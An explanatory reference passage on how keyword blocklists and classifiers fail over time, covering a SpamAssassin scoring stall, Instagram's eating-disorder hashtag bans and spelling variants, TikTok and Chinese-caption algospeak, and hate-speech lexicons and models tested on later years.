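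Even finished bug fixes had to wait. If the date bug had appeared that week, its fix would also have been delayed unless someone had found a way around the nightly job. The failure email to maintainers showed only the network results, so they couldn't tell from it whether the other set would have succeeded. Hardin expected the process to recover by itself at the end of the week.

A similar stall in March 2023 lasted more than 15 days. A user reported it in *For more than 15 days I've been getting "no fresh updates"*, a bug report quoting the message sa-update kept displaying. The message was accurate, but the user couldn't tell from it whether the rules needed no changes or the process had broken down. Someone replied that this wasn't a bug. A maintainer then explained that the project had only 5,105 recent spam messages and required 60,000. The maintainer described the testing system as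 "operating as designed", because it had not based scores on too small a sample.

The case for stopping was stronger in 2023 than in April 2026, because the shortage of messages reduced precision much more. A rule that matches 0.25% of spam would match about 150 messages in a sample of 60,000, with a typical random error of 8%. In the 2023 sample of 5,105, it would match about 13, with an error of 28%. At the target rate of one false positive in 2,500, a sample of 100,000 legitimate messages would contain about 40 false positives, with an error of 16%. The April 2026 sample of 66,682 would contain about 27, with an error of 19%. These figures assume random samples, but losing a large contributor may also change the kinds of mail collected.

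Hardin proposed keeping the minimum but limiting the effect of a shortage. The job would save a copy of the current scores before it started, then calculate the two sets independently. If one set failed, the job would publish that set's previous scores with the other set's new ones. It would stop only if both failed. Hardin also wanted the program that combines the sets to stop if a file of scores was missing. Otherwise it could give every network rule a score of 0.001, which would effectively disable those rules without warning.

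The repair would let bug fixes through, but it wouldn't supply the missing mail. It could also make a long shortage harder for users to notice, because updates would keep arriving while half the scores stayed the same. Hardin's version would record any reused scores in the note that accompanies each code change, where a maintainer could see them but most users wouldn't look.

It is unclear whether the project adopted the repair. In its June 2026 report to Apache's board, the project said maintenance of its update system was "continuing smoothly" and did not mention the stall or Hardin's proposal. The project had 32 people with permission to change its code, the newest of whom had joined in March 2024.

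## Instagram's ban on eating-disorder hashtags

In April 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Users changed the spelling, and searches for many of the new spellings still worked. The main studies of this ban cover Instagram from 2011 to about 2018, and the company has since blocked more hashtags and changed its search rules.

### What Instagram blocked

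Users add hashtags, which are words or phrases preceded by a # sign, to a post so that people who don't follow them can find it. In early 2012, journalists criticised Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr for hosting "pro-eating-disorder" communities, which present conditions such as anorexia as a way of life rather than an illness. All three platforms had announced countermeasures by May (Gerrard, 2018, *Beyond the hashtag*).

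Instagram made tags such as "thinspiration", "probulimia" and "proanorexia" unsearchable, according to The Next Web's *Instagram restricts 'thinspiration' hashtags and bans accounts that glorify self-harm like cutting* (2012). BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat* reports that Instagram put a warning, with a link to a help organisation, over posts whose tags had some association with self-harm but didn't necessarily promote it. Users could still add a blocked tag to a post, but nobody could find the post by searching for that tag.

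Instagram also changed its written guidelines. It would disable accounts that urged people to embrace an eating disorder but allow posts that raised awareness or supported recovery. A hashtag list can't make that distinction, because someone in recovery and someone promoting the illness may use the same tag.

Platforms had practical reasons to act on hashtags. Gerrard notes that software for recognising what a photo showed was unreliable. In 2015, the photo site Flickr automatically labelled pictures of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym". Human moderators had only seconds to judge each post. Software could easily read a hashtag, and the user had already described the post with it.

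Instagram users write their own hashtags. Unlike SpamAssassin's scores, Instagram's search block depended on a single match, so changing one letter of a tag could be enough to avoid it. A post can also carry several tags, and people can still find it through any tag missing from the list, even if Instagram has blocked all the others.

### 672 spellings of 17 tags

Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder posts from 2011 to 2014, covering more than a year before the ban and more than two years after it. They started with 17 tags that Instagram had blocked or added a warning to, then looked for *lexical variants*, which are altered spellings that readers still understand as the original word. For example, "thyghgapp" is a variant of "thighgap".

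The team found 672 variants, an average of about 40 per original tag. "Thighgap" had 107, according to Georgia Tech's press release *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*. In it, Chancellor said that people "pretty much stopped using the banned terms" but stayed in touch through the new ones.

A list of only the 17 original tags would match 17 of the 689 spellings, or 2.5%. Its coverage of posts could be much higher or lower, depending on how many posts use each spelling. Gerrard, citing earlier research, reports that the blocked terms varied from day to day and that Instagram never published a complete list. Researchers therefore couldn't run the 2012 list on posts from 2014 and count the misses, as Guerra's team did with old versions of SpamAssassin.

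The variants became more complex over the years, possibly because Instagram blocked the simplest ones and users had to move further from the original spelling. Users may also have altered one another's variants for fun or to show that they belonged, which would increase complexity even if Instagram blocked nothing new. Some variants, such as "anaaaaa" for "ana" (short for anorexia), may not be attempts at evasion, since people often repeat a letter for emphasis.

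### Matching words that are almost the same

An exact-match blocklist misses every new spelling, and adding all the likely ones in advance is hard, even for a single word. "Thighgap" has 434 variants that differ by one inserted, deleted or replaced letter, and tens of thousands that differ by two, more than Microsoft's blocklist service can hold. Most are unreadable, but a maintainer can't easily predict which ones people will adopt.

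A rule can instead block any word that is close enough in spelling to a listed one. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one word into another. Changing "thighgap" to "thightgap" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1. The table gives the edit distances for variants the researchers published and for some other words.

| Listed tag | Word to compare | Edit distance | Relation to the listed tag |
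|---|---|---|---|
| thighgap | thightgap | 1 | Variant |
| thighgap | thyghgapp | 2 | Variant |
| thighgap | thygap | 3 | Variant |
| thinspiration | thynspiration | 1 | Variant |
| thinspiration | inspiration | 2 | Ordinary word |
| thinspiration | thynspo | 7 | Variant |
| ana | anna | 1 | Name |
| ana | anaaaaa | 4 | Variant |
| ana | anatips | 4 | Tag with a different use |

A limit of one edit catches only two of the six variants and blocks the name "Anna". A limit of two also catches "thyghgapp", but it blocks "inspiration", a word people use for art, travel and cooking.

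A rule that blocks any tag within a set number of single-letter edits of a banned tag works worst when the banned tag is short. To match "anaaaaa" to "ana", the rule must allow four edits. Every word of four letters or fewer is within four edits of "ana", so the rule would also block "cat", "home" and "love". Chancellor and colleagues show another limitation by comparing "anaaaaa" with "anatips". Edit distance doesn't distinguish between them because both are four edits from "ana", even though the first only stretches the word and the second combines it with another word and serves a different purpose.

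Allowing more edits for longer words doesn't solve the problem. To catch "thygap", a rule must allow three edits to the eight-letter "thighgap", or 38% of the word's length. At that percentage, it would allow four edits to the thirteen-letter "thinspiration" and still block "inspiration", which is only two edits away.

Other simple methods also miss variants or block unrelated tags. Software can reduce each run of repeated letters to one before it checks the blocklist. This catches "anaaaaa", which becomes "ana", but it misses "anatips" and blocks "Anna", which also becomes "ana". A rule that blocks any tag containing "ana" catches both "anaaaaa" and "anatips", but it also blocks "banana" and "Canada". Even an exact match on "ana" produces false positives, because Ana is a common name.

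A maintainer can exempt words such as "inspiration", but must then keep a second list current. Spelling rules also can't catch a user who replaces the listed word with an unrelated one.

How loose the rule should be depends on what a match does. Blocking "inspiration" would be a serious mistake if a match hid all the results, but someone who searches for "Anna" loses very little if it only adds a link to a help organisation above the results. In the press release, Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and putting such links on the results page, or offering recovery-related terms in the search box. A platform could use loose matching to add those links and block only exact matches. The study didn't test how users would respond to any of these designs.

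### Did the ban make things worse?

Chancellor and colleagues found 15 to 30% more participation and support in communities that used the variants, which the press release describes as more likes and comments than on the original tags. Tags used alongside the variants also expressed more self-harm and vulnerability. According to the press release, posts with the variants discussed isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

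The study doesn't establish the claim in Georgia Tech's headline that banning words "Makes It Worse", and the paper cautions against a causal conclusion. It has no comparison group of similar users on a platform without a ban, or using tags that weren't banned. The people who switched to new spellings may already have been the most committed or most unwell members before Instagram blocked anything. If casual users dropped out and committed ones stayed, the average post would become more extreme even if no individual changed.

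Instagram's growth could have the same effect on likes and comments. BuzzFeed News reports that Instagram grew from 1 million to 15 million users in 2011, so later posts had a larger potential audience. Suppose every post gets 20 likes in the early years and 26 in the later ones, whatever its tag. If 80% of posts with original tags are early, but only 10% of posts with variants are, the originals average 21.2 likes and the variants average 25.4. The variants get about 20% more likes even though the ban had no effect.

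The ban may still have increased engagement. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, pointed out that before the ban a search brought up only the word a person typed, but afterwards it brought up dozens of similar terms that Instagram hadn't blocked. A block could plausibly expose someone to more material this way, but that needs a separate test.

More engagement per post doesn't mean more harm overall. If a ban halves the number of posts and each remaining post gets 30% more likes, total likes fall by 35%. Neither figure measures how many people never saw the posts because a search returned nothing. Gerrard thinks search blocks seem designed for newcomers rather than for people who already belong to these networks.

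Researchers could have used Tumblr as a rough comparison, because in 2012 it showed a help message for the same kinds of search but didn't block the results. They could have compared how engagement changed on the two platforms before and after that spring, though the platforms' users also differed in other ways. A stronger test would be to block a randomly chosen half of a set of similar tags and follow the same users over time.

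### Posts without a hashtag

Chancellor's team studied tagged posts, so its results can't show how much similar content was untagged. Gerrard looked for untagged posts by starting from accounts whose names, profiles or captions referred to eating disorders. Gerrard found 96 such accounts on Instagram, 74 of them public, and on Tumblr examined 20 posts from each of 50 blogs.

| Platform | Posts examined | With at least one hashtag | Without any |
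|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1,612 | 561 (35%) | 1,051 (65%) |
| Tumblr | 1,000 | 218 (22%) | 782 (78%) |
| Both | 2,612 | 779 (30%) | 1,833 (70%) |

A blocklist of every possible hashtag variant could have matched at most 35% of these Instagram posts. The true share would be lower, since many of the hashtags were probably harmless.

Gerrard suggests that users avoided hashtags because they knew platforms were watching them. The counts alone can't confirm this, because they include no posts from before 2012 and no ordinary accounts for comparison, and many people post photos without tags for no particular reason. The method is also more likely to pick up accounts that identify themselves in their profiles, whose owners may need tags less.

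Users who left out hashtags could still recognise one another. Some put abbreviations in their profiles that are also common on fitness and nutrition accounts, so blocking those abbreviations would produce many false positives. Others wrote that they were "not pro-anything". Gerrard reads this partly as a message to moderators, but some users may have meant it. Many accounts also mixed harmful material with posts about recovery, and a keyword rule can't separate these cases.

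The platforms' own recommendations were another gap in moderation. Gerrard didn't post, follow anyone or like anything on the research accounts, but after Gerrard saved some posts, Instagram began recommending similar ones and Pinterest emailed related suggestions almost daily. Gerrard found that Instagram's hashtag restrictions mostly worked for hashtag searches but didn't stop the content from reaching people who weren't searching.

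### Instagram's search rules since 2018

In 2018, a BBC investigation found that Instagram's search box was suggesting alternative spellings of known pro-eating-disorder terms, including 38 for one popular term. Instagram then made more tags unsearchable and added health warnings to others, according to the BBC report carried in Slashdot's *Instagram Tightens Eating Disorder Filters*. Instagram already had software that could connect a listed word with its variants, but it was using that software to help people search while the block still missed those variants.

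Instagram's parent company, Meta, later put more emphasis on help. In *How We're Supporting People Affected by Eating Disorders and Negative Body Image* (2021), it announced that searches related to eating disorders would show more resources from experts.

Instagram still blocks search terms related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), Meta extended the blocks for teenagers to a wider range of terms, such as "alcohol" and "gore". It said it was "working to make sure" that misspellings of these terms would be blocked too, and repeated this promise six months later, in April 2026, in *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026). Meta was therefore still describing the blocking of misspellings as unfinished fourteen years after the first ban, at least for the newer terms.

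Outside tests suggest that the older terms had the same weakness. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a report by child-safety groups, describes tests of 47 Instagram safety features with made-up teenage and adult accounts in March, June and July 2025. Eight features worked fully and nine worked with limitations. The other 30 got the worst rating, which meant that a feature was no longer available or that a user could get around it in less than three minutes. These included all eight features for sensitive content, among them the search protections.

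Slightly misspelled searches about self-harm and eating disorders led to harmful accounts, although Meta's AI assistant correctly identified the topic on the same screen. The testers inferred that the block used "a narrow blacklist of search terms". They recommended that Instagram show help for a wide variety of such searches, in any spelling or language, as many search engines do. Their tests show that the protections could fail, but not how often teenagers encountered such failures.

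Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content. Reuters confirmed some of the findings in its own tests, described in *Teens still at risk on Instagram despite safety features* (2025). In one test, a phrase a single edit away from a blocked one brought up anorexia-related content on a teenage account.

Reuters also saw internal documents in which safety staff warned that Meta had failed to maintain its automated systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content. An automated system that replaces a word list therefore still needs upkeep. Staff separately acknowledged that Meta was slow to update a list of search terms used by potential child predators. A spokesman said the company had since addressed the search-term problems by combining a new automated system with human input.

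The Cybersafety Research Center, a joint project of New York University and Northeastern University, ran a broader audit from December 2025 to June 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. It tested 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A feature passed if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* reports that 51 failed, and that some of the failures let users bypass restrictions on eating-disorder content.

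That total covers four platforms, so it isn't a failure rate for Instagram alone. It includes features that worked but were hard to find in the settings. It also can't show whether Instagram improved after the 2025 tests, because those tests used different features and criteria. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that the companies largely disputed the findings.

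In October 2026, Meta began notifying parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms on Facebook or Instagram, according to *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens' suicide, self-harm searches* (Broderick, 2026). If Meta detects these searches by matching a list of exact terms, a misspelled search won't count towards an alert, and parents won't be told it was missed.

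## Coded words on TikTok and in Chinese video captions

*Algospeak* means coded words that users adopt because they believe software will penalize the ordinary ones. Examples include "unalive" for "kill" or "die", "seggs" for "sex" and "accountant" for "sex worker". Some of these words are respellings, like the altered hashtags on Instagram, but others look nothing like the words they replace.

### Respelling a word and replacing it

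A respelled word still resembles the original, so software can often connect the two. If a program changes the dollar sign in "le$bean" to an s, the result is one edit away from "lesbian". "Unalive" is six edits away from "kill", too many for any usable spelling rule to connect them, and only two away from "alive", which means the opposite of "unalive". Someone therefore has to add "unalive" to the blocklist by hand.

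Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Among the New Words*, describe seven ways TikTok users disguise words. In "unalive", a familiar prefix is used in a new way, while "accountant" is an existing word with a hidden second meaning. A blocklist maintainer could block "unalive" with few side effects while it was still rare, but blocking "accountant" would also hide tax advice.

Some code words develop in more than one step. Users first disguised "lesbian" as "le$bean", which TikTok's text-to-speech feature read aloud as "le dollar bean". The linguist Kendra Calhoun, interviewed by Yates (2024) in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, says lesbian users then adopted the mispronunciation as a name for themselves.

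### Interviews with 19 TikTok creators

In June 2022, three researchers compiled 70 algospeak terms and searched for each one on TikTok. They had to skip videos that used a term literally. For example, some users write "cornucopia" for "homophobia", but the search also returned videos about actual cornucopias. Three terms returned no videos: "ouid" (weed), "sewer slide" (suicide) and "kermit sewer slide" (commit suicide). For these, TikTok showed a reminder of its guidelines or a crisis helpline instead, so its search function already recognised some code words.

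The researchers messaged 198 creators and interviewed 19 of them, aged 19 to 32, in the United States, Britain and Canada. The creators made videos about subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ life, race, books and comedy. They said they used algospeak mainly to avoid unjustified removals while making sure their audience could still find and understand the videos.

Most of the creators believed that TikTok searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords. Some thought it also scanned speech, and one sex educator whispered words like "vulva" for that reason. Others wrote "fake body" on videos of lightly dressed people because they believed this would keep the software from treating the video as nudity.

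The creators mainly complained that the software ignored context. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said that TikTok had removed a video as harassment because its caption contained the word "harassment". Similar videos stayed up when the creator disguised the word. Several creators also believed that TikTok was biased against the LGBTQ, Black or disabled communities they belonged to or supported. Calhoun found that people of all backgrounds censored their own words, but that those most afraid of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. Calhoun notes that TikTok publishes no statistics showing how often suppression happens.

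The interviews are good evidence of what these creators believed but weaker evidence of what TikTok's software did, because the researchers recruited people who used algospeak and couldn't see TikTok's decisions. One creator estimated that algospeak was 90% effective. Without the success rate of similar videos that use ordinary words, that estimate doesn't show whether algospeak helps, since TikTok might leave 90% of those videos alone too.

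### Altered words in 200,913 Chinese videos

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured how often creators alter words in 200,913 Chinese videos from 96 YouTube channels. The videos retell film plots, so they contain a lot of captions and violence. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had far more followers. Zhao therefore thinks the creators altered their captions mainly with Chinese platforms in mind.

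The captions were part of the video image, so Zhao first extracted them with text-recognition software. Zhao then used a version of the language model GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 20 examples, to identify altered words and predict the originals. Zhao checked every prediction, kept 2,067 altered terms, and then counted how often each word appeared in its altered and ordinary forms.

Creators altered words in three ways:

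- They replaced Chinese characters with letters from pinyin, the standard system for writing Chinese sounds in the Latin alphabet. For example, 警察 (*jingcha*, "police") became "j察".
- They split a word or left part of it out.
- They used an emoji or another expression, such as "Uncle Hat" for the police.

Zhao counted only the pinyin alterations because the others were too hard to detect reliably. The figures are therefore a lower bound and exclude replacements like "unalive".

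| Topic | Altered occurrences | Share of all occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.23% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.18% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.65% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.79% |
| Medical | 1,046 | 1.18% |
| All 15 topics | 89,765 | 2.71% |

About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an alteration. Even words that some creators disguised appeared in their ordinary form about 97% of the time, so a blocklist of the ordinary forms would have matched most occurrences. It would have done much worse on the roughly 9% of videos with an alteration rate above 10%.

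The dictionary contains few explicitly forbidden terms, such as variants of Chinese president Xi Jinping's name. Zhao suspects creators avoided such subjects altogether because the penalties were too severe. A low alteration rate can therefore mean either that people feel free to use a word or that they are too afraid to mention the subject.

### Perceived and actual moderation

Creators' alterations of "first" and "most" show how people can come to think a real rule covers more than it does. Chinese law bans absolute claims in advertising, such as "the best", and Douyin enforces the ban against merchants. Creators also disguised these words when only retelling a film. A vice-president of Douyin said the restriction applied only to online selling and that the supposed need to write "mi" for "money" was a rumour, but many creators kept altering their captions.

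Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation matter more than the actual rules. The study supports part of this claim, but Zhao didn't measure what Douyin's software did, and the company's denials aren't conclusive. Creators also seem to have taken some account of the real rule. They altered "most" and similar words 3.0% of the time in the 498 videos with a paid advertisement, compared with 2.2% in videos that the same channels posted on the same days without one. For words about killing, the rate was lower in the videos with advertisements, at 3.6% against 6.5%, which Zhao can't explain.

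Creators can use commercial tools marketed as detecting risky words. Zhao tried two of them on a 5% sample of the captions, after restoring the original words. Together they flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and they raised about 4,000 flags on words that creators had left alone. The Washington Post's *Internet 'algospeak' is changing our language in real time* (2022) describes shared documents in which TikTok creators list hundreds of words they suspect are risky. Creators are unlikely to notice if such a list goes out of date, because they avoid the words on it and so don't find out whether those words are still risky.

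In *The words you can't say on the internet* (BBC News, 2025), YouTube says it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok also call the idea a myth. However, Meta blocks certain search terms on Instagram, and TikTok's search blocked at least three code words in 2022. The BBC also lists cases in which platforms promoted or suppressed content without telling users. In 2019, for example, leaked documents showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people who were "ugly", poor or disabled. That instruction was for human moderators, so it isn't evidence of a word list.

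People can also adopt a code when there is no sign of suppression. In August 2025, thousands of users described protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles as a "music festival". BBC News reports that there was no evidence that platforms were hiding news of the protests, and it quotes a video in which the linguist Adam Aleksic said that platforms generally allowed such coverage. Viewers enjoyed being in on the joke, so the coded videos spread further than ordinary ones. Users then took this as proof that the platforms were censoring the ordinary words.

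A fairer test would be to post pairs of videos that differ in only one word, such as "kill" versus "unalive", from randomly chosen accounts and compare the videos' audiences. Neither Zhao nor the researchers who interviewed the TikTok creators did this.

### Lawful speech and harmful speech in the same code

Many people who use algospeak are discussing lawful subjects, contrary to a common assumption in research on evasion that only malicious users change their behaviour. A filter that blocks "sex", for example, will wrongly block a sex educator's video. If the educator writes "seggs" instead, the video gets through, and the filter's coverage of harmful videos doesn't fall until people who post them start using the word too.

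If a maintainer then adds "seggs" to the list, the filter catches those harmful posts but also blocks the educator again. The interviewed creators believed this was already happening. They said TikTok gradually learned popular code words and restricted them regardless of context. Some switched to emojis and gestures, which would be harder for software to interpret but could also confuse viewers.

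But platforms that leave code words alone can miss harmful content. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) reports research on far-right TikTok accounts that used coded language to evade moderation and signal group membership. In an earlier example from The Washington Post, anti-vaccine groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party". Anti-vaccine influencers on Instagram called vaccinated people "swimmers". Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people with racist views can use the same emojis and creative spellings as the people they target.

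As with Instagram's hashtags, a word list can't distinguish between groups that use the same word. Adding "swimmers" would catch some vaccine misinformation, but also posts about swimming clubs. To avoid either missing the misinformation or flagging harmless posts, a moderator has to check the rest of the post or the account's history. Lists of hateful words have a similar problem with insults whose meaning has shifted.

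### How "unalive" became an ordinary word

Dictionary.com dates the older senses of *unalive*, such as "lifeless", to the 1820s, and the sense "to kill" to between 2015 and 2020. In *From cool to selfie to slay*, an interview on the Illinois public radio station WILL, Aleksic traces the modern use slightly further back, to a 2013 Spider-Man meme that users remixed in 2018 as a meme about the game Roblox. People who discussed mental health on TikTok then adopted the word so they could share their experiences and useful resources.

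In 2022, The Washington Post reported that young people spoke of "becoming unalive" to have frank conversations about suicide. "Unalive" later spread to people who had no filter to avoid. Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had become what some would call ordinary "Gen Z slang". As an example of its use offline, Aleksic cites a 2024 display about the singer Kurt Cobain at a Seattle museum.

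Merriam-Webster's entry for *unalive* (2025) lists the word as a verb with all the usual forms. One of its examples is a joke about forgetting to buy bread: "Grandma almost unalived me." Another comes from a Newsweek story about dogs that had not killed a skunk.

In its early years on TikTok, "unalive" was a fairly good sign that a post concerned death or suicide, though many of those posts offered support. People now also use it in jokes and animal stories. A filter that blocks "unalive" to catch posts encouraging suicide would therefore make many of the same mistakes as one that blocks "kill", which people also use in jokes.

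Although "unalive" is widely used, Dash (2026) writes in *We are going to kill "unalive"* that people born in the 20th century usually don't know the word unless they have children or study internet culture. An older moderator might therefore miss its meaning in a post that a teenager would understand. Dash also suggests that users may be avoiding a penalty that doesn't exist, because nobody wants to find out by using the ordinary word.

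### How long code words last, and whether language models understand them

"Unalive" has lasted unusually long for a word of this kind. Calhoun says some code words are popular only briefly, while others spread to new platforms or into offline speech. "Accountant" was in use before TikTok existed. In an interview with Aleksic, Scientific American remarks that internet words now rise and fall within days or weeks instead of months, but this is an unmeasured impression of slang in general. Zhao found no clear change in how often creators altered words on the main topics, but most of the channels dated only from 2024, so the study couldn't follow individual words for long.

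How long a code word stays in use affects what a maintainer gains by adding it to a blocklist. A term that lasts two weeks may disappear before anyone lists it, and the late entry may then block people who use the word innocently. Maintainers have plenty of time to list a term that lasts ten years, but it is more likely to become ordinary speech.

A language model can sometimes work out an unfamiliar word from its context, which a blocklist can't do. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested seven models on 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation that they had disguised in various ways. The models had to recognise the misinformation and, in a separate task, recover the original words. Simple respellings barely hindered them, but code words caused much more trouble in both tasks.

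The test was small and only in English, and all seven models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also wrote the disguised sentences themselves, so the results are limited evidence of how models handle established terms like "unalive". Models can learn such terms from dictionaries and millions of posts, so newly invented codes are probably harder for any model.

Coded words are harder for people to understand too. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, told the BBC about calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several videos about him. Pearlman said much of the audience wouldn't know who that was. A code has to become widely known to reach a large audience, and by then a moderator or a newly trained model can learn it too. But the meaning of "unalive" alone doesn't show whether a post encourages suicide, offers help or makes a joke.

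## Hate-word lists and hate-speech classifiers tested on later years

Lists of hateful words have the same weakness as a filter for "unalive", because a word alone often doesn't show what its writer means. Researchers have tested these lists, and the classifiers that might replace them, on posts from different years. Several papers report steep declines in performance, but much of the decline comes from how the researchers measured it.

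### Words with a harmless and an insulting sense

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for words whose meanings have shifted between harmless and insulting. They combined nine lexicons, including Hatebase, a public database of slurs that internet users helped compile, then narrowed the list in stages.

| Stage | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Nine lexicons pooled | 21,263 |
| Singular words of at least four letters with a detailed Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
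| At least one derogatory and one neutral sense, and neither very rare nor very common | 2,503 |
| A language model, shown only the definitions, finds both kinds of meaning | 522 |
| Two models judge the word offensive in one era but not in the other | 23 |
| The researchers check each word by hand | 19 |

The final list of 19 words includes "snowflake", "karen", "curry" and "ratchet". It greatly understates how many listed words are ambiguous, since 2,503 entries already had both a neutral and a derogatory sense. The later stages looked for a change over time, and the models' judgments were unstable, with two runs of the same model sharing only about 20% of the words they picked. The researchers had chosen five of the 19 words in advance as examples the method should find.

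"Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the paper's collection of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and 1,923 times in its collection of online posts from 2001 to 2024. These counts combine the literal and insulting senses, so they don't show how often the posts use the word as an insult. A blocklist has the same limitation because it matches the word in both a weather report and a political taunt.

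Editing a blocklist can't solve the problem when a word becomes an insult but keeps its ordinary meaning. *Hatevolution* gives the example of "gammon", a British word for ham that became a political insult. Suppose that 100 posts a week mention the meat. A list without "gammon" handles them all correctly. If another 150 posts a week then start using the word as an insult, the list misses all 150, and adding "gammon" would also block the 100 posts about food. A maintainer could add a longer phrase such as "you gammon" instead, but the list would still miss insults that don't use that phrase.

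People sometimes give a word a second meaning on purpose. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* reports that in 2016, users of the forum 4chan began replacing slurs with the names of technology companies, such as "Google" and "Skype". A platform that blocked those names would hide far more ordinary posts than hateful ones.

All 19 words in *HALTT* moved from a harmless sense towards an insulting one. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, old newspapers that rarely printed slurs. The list therefore can't be used to estimate how often the opposite happens, as when a community reclaims a slur and a blocklist starts to flag friendly conversations between the community's members.

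### What the 76% figure measures

*HALTT* reports that keyword matching produced false-positive rates "as high as 76%" in an earlier study, *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017). However, the 76% in that study is not a false-positive rate.

Davidson's team collected the tweets of 33,458 people who had used words listed in Hatebase. From these, the team took about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed word and asked at least three people to label each one.

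| Majority label | Share of matched tweets |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% |
| Offensive, but not hate speech | 76% |
| Neither | 16.6% |

Of the matched tweets, 76% were offensive but not hate speech. About 95% of the list's matches were wrong if it is meant to catch only hate speech, but about 81% were right if it is meant to catch offensive language in general.

The team couldn't calculate the list's false-positive rate, because that requires a count of all harmless tweets and every tweet in the sample contained a listed word. The rate could be very low even if most matches were wrong. For example, if 10,000 tweets in a million matched the list and 95% of those matches were wrong, the list would have flagged 9,500 of almost a million harmless tweets, or about 1%. The team couldn't measure the list's coverage either, because the sample left out any hateful tweets without a listed word. They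 also couldn't measure decay, because they tested the list only once. Some entries, such as "bird" and "charlie", matched innocuous tweets and were probably poor from the start. Davidson and colleagues recommended a shorter list with fewer wrong matches.

They also trained a classifier on the labelled tweets. It found 61% of the hate speech, and 44% of the tweets it flagged were hate speech, compared with 5% of those matched by the list. But every hateful tweet in the training data contained a listed word, so a classifier trained this way may miss the same hate speech as the list.

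### Italian tweets from 2018 and 2019

Researchers usually measure a classifier's performance over time with the F1 score, which combines coverage with *precision*, the share of flagged posts that are truly hateful:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. The imaginary filter at the start of this reference has 94.7% precision, 90% coverage and an F1 of 0.92. When harmful messages become ten times rarer, its F1 drops to 0.73, although its error rates stay the same.

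This matters for *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020), an early and often cited study. The team trained classifiers on about 11,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, most of them about immigrants and minorities, then tested the classifiers on roughly 2,000 tweets from each of six later months. The better classifier was AlBERTo, a language model originally trained on a large collection of Italian tweets. The bottom row of this table is calculated from the other figures.

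| | September 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled hateful | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| F1 | 0.557 | 0.330 |
| Precision | 0.600 | 0.218 |
| Coverage | 0.535 | 0.707 |
| False-positive rate | About 17% | About 24% |

The fall in the share of hateful tweets is enough to explain the whole drop in AlBERTo's F1. If AlBERTo had kept its September coverage and false-positive rate, its F1 in February would have been about 0.32. It did decay in one respect, because its false-positive rate worsened, but its coverage improved. Florio and colleagues took the falling F1 as a sign that language had changed, though they acknowledged that the smaller share of hateful tweets probably contributed. They also suspected that the people labelling the tweets had become inconsistent, because their guidelines used examples from earlier years.

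The study's evidence for retraining is stronger, because it compares two versions of AlBERTo on the same tweets. A version trained on the five months before February scored 0.429 on the February tweets, against 0.330 for the version trained on older data. The recently trained version raised fewer false alarms, with a false-positive rate of only about 9%, but it missed more hate speech, with coverage of 54% instead of 71%. Part of the difference may be due to truncation rather than age, because Twitter's software had cut many of the older tweets off at 140 characters, while the recent training tweets came from the same full-length collection as the test tweets.

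### Twenty language models on comments from 2017 to 2022

*Hatevolution* asked 20 models to label online comments as "respectful" or "toxic". For each year *t*, it calculated one F1 score for hateful comments and another for harmless ones, and averaged the two to get F1*ₜ*. It then averaged the results over all *T* years:

time-sensitive macro F1 = (1/*T*) × Σ F1*ₜ*

GPT-4o did best, with an average of 0.71. The average doesn't show whether a model's performance is stable, since a model that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 can get the same result as one that stays at 0.7. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful comments fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the other models also did worse on hateful comments in 2022 than in 2017 and better on harmless ones. *Hatevolution* suggests that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones.

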